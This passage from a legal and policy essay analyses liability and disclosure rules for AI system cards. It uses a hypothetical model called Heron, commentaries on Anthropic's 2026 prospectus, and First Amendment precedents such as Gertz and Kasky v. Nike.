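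Van der Merwe and colleagues urge legislatures to be careful about letting compliance protect a developer from liability. Courts normally treat obeying safety rules as necessary but not sufficient, so a developer still has a reason to deal with dangers the rules miss. Competition between verifiers is another weakness, since developers could choose the most lenient one. Clark and Hadfield answer that the government can withdraw the licence of a verifier that doesn't meet the government's goals. That would work for common failures, but a lenient verifier could go unnoticed for years if the disaster it was meant to prevent was rare.

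If passing an audit protected Heron's developer only from penalties for honest mistakes on the card, the hospital would be no worse off. If it also blocked injury lawsuits, the hospital would bear its $3 million loss because an auditor had approved the developer's work. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments require audits of the models they buy, with the strictest requirements in areas such as health and defence. This would reward developers for passing audits without taking anything from victims.

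### Gadinis and Chakravorti on Anthropic's prospectus

Two commentaries published on October 30, 2026, a few days after Anthropic filed its prospectus, discuss what else the company should disclose. Gadinis (2026), a Berkeley Law professor, praises Anthropic for writing its own safety rules and explaining its decisions, but thinks it is weaker at monitoring and reporting failures. He points to corporate scandals from Equity Funding in 1973 to FTX in 2022, in which insiders knew of the problem long before outsiders did. At Anthropic, even the staff may not know of a problem. The company warned investors that its monitoring doesn't cover every use of its models, and that it may lose sight of some of its own processes as Claude writes most of its code.

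Gadinis sees the embedded evaluator as Anthropic's attempt to solve this problem. An evaluator inside the company could learn what insiders know, such as the warning that Heron's developer left off its card. Whether the public would also learn of it depends on what the evaluator is allowed to publish. Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

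Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects instead that the prospectus omits the harm Anthropic's products could do to people other than its shareholders. Chakravorti proposes that the company also file a "Public Risk Statement" covering that harm. Delaware already requires a public benefit corporation like Anthropic to report periodically on how it has served those it affects, but Chakravorti thinks Anthropic's reports describe its efforts more than their results.

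The statement would draw on harms that have already occurred. Chakravorti and Oxfam have compiled a register of 103 AI risks, which records who was harmed and whether a remedy exists. The examples include a person in the Netherlands wrongly flagged by a fraud-detection algorithm and a doctor in Poland who lost skills by relying too much on AI. Anthropic would have to explain who checks the AI's work and whether they have the time, records and authority to overrule it. Chakravorti argues that investors need this information too, because AI looks more profitable than it is if nobody counts the cost of checking it.

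This would correct one of Section 11's main shortcomings as a model for system cards, its definition of a material fact by what matters to a buyer. But strict liability would do little to make such a statement accurate. Apart from facts about who checks what, much of it would be judgements about harm to society, which *Omnicare* protects if they are sincere and have a fair basis. Some harms in the register also involve other organisations' systems, about which Anthropic may know no more than anyone else.

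### Free-speech limits

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits how far legislatures can punish false statements. The amendment does not protect false or misleading commercial speech, such as advertising, and the Supreme Court has long accepted that governments may regulate what companies tell investors. Debate on matters of public concern gets much more protection. In *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), the Court held that states could not make publishers liable for defamation without fault, because the fear of paying for honest mistakes would also discourage them from publishing true statements.

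Heron's card helps to sell a product and also contributes to a public debate about dangerous technology. If a court treated the card as commercial speech, strict liability would probably be constitutional. Otherwise, the state might have to prove at least negligence.

The closest precedent is Kasky v. Nike. In the late 1990s, critics accused Nike of mistreating workers in its suppliers' Asian factories, and the company defended itself in press releases and in letters to newspapers and universities. Marc Kasky, a Californian activist, sued under the state's Unfair Competition Law, claiming that these statements were false. In 2002 the California Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that they were commercial speech, because Nike was making factual claims about its own business to potential customers. The US Supreme Court took the case but dismissed it without deciding the question, and Nike settled for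 $1.5 million.

By that reasoning, the refusal figure and the ten days of testing would be commercial speech. The judgement about biological weapons is harder to classify, because scientists disagree about how to assess that risk and the public has an interest in hearing the argument. The case also shows that a company may respond to a lawsuit by publishing less. Nike decided not to publish its next corporate responsibility report while the lawsuit was going on.

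A legislature could respond to such silence by requiring disclosure, but the First Amendment limits that too. Governments can generally require sellers to disclose plain, uncontroversial facts about their products. But in 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and misinformation. A law requiring a developer to publish the number of harmful requests Heron declined would be easier to defend than one requiring it to publish an opinion on whether Heron could cause a catastrophe.

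Evaluators that publish their own findings have a stronger claim to protection than developers, since they aren't selling the model. Credit-rating agencies have often defended themselves in court by arguing that a rating is an opinion on a matter of public concern. In 2009 a federal judge in New York rejected that defence for ratings the agencies had given only to a select group of investors. A law that made evaluators liable only for statements they agreed to certify in a developer's card would therefore be safer than one that also covered their independent reports.
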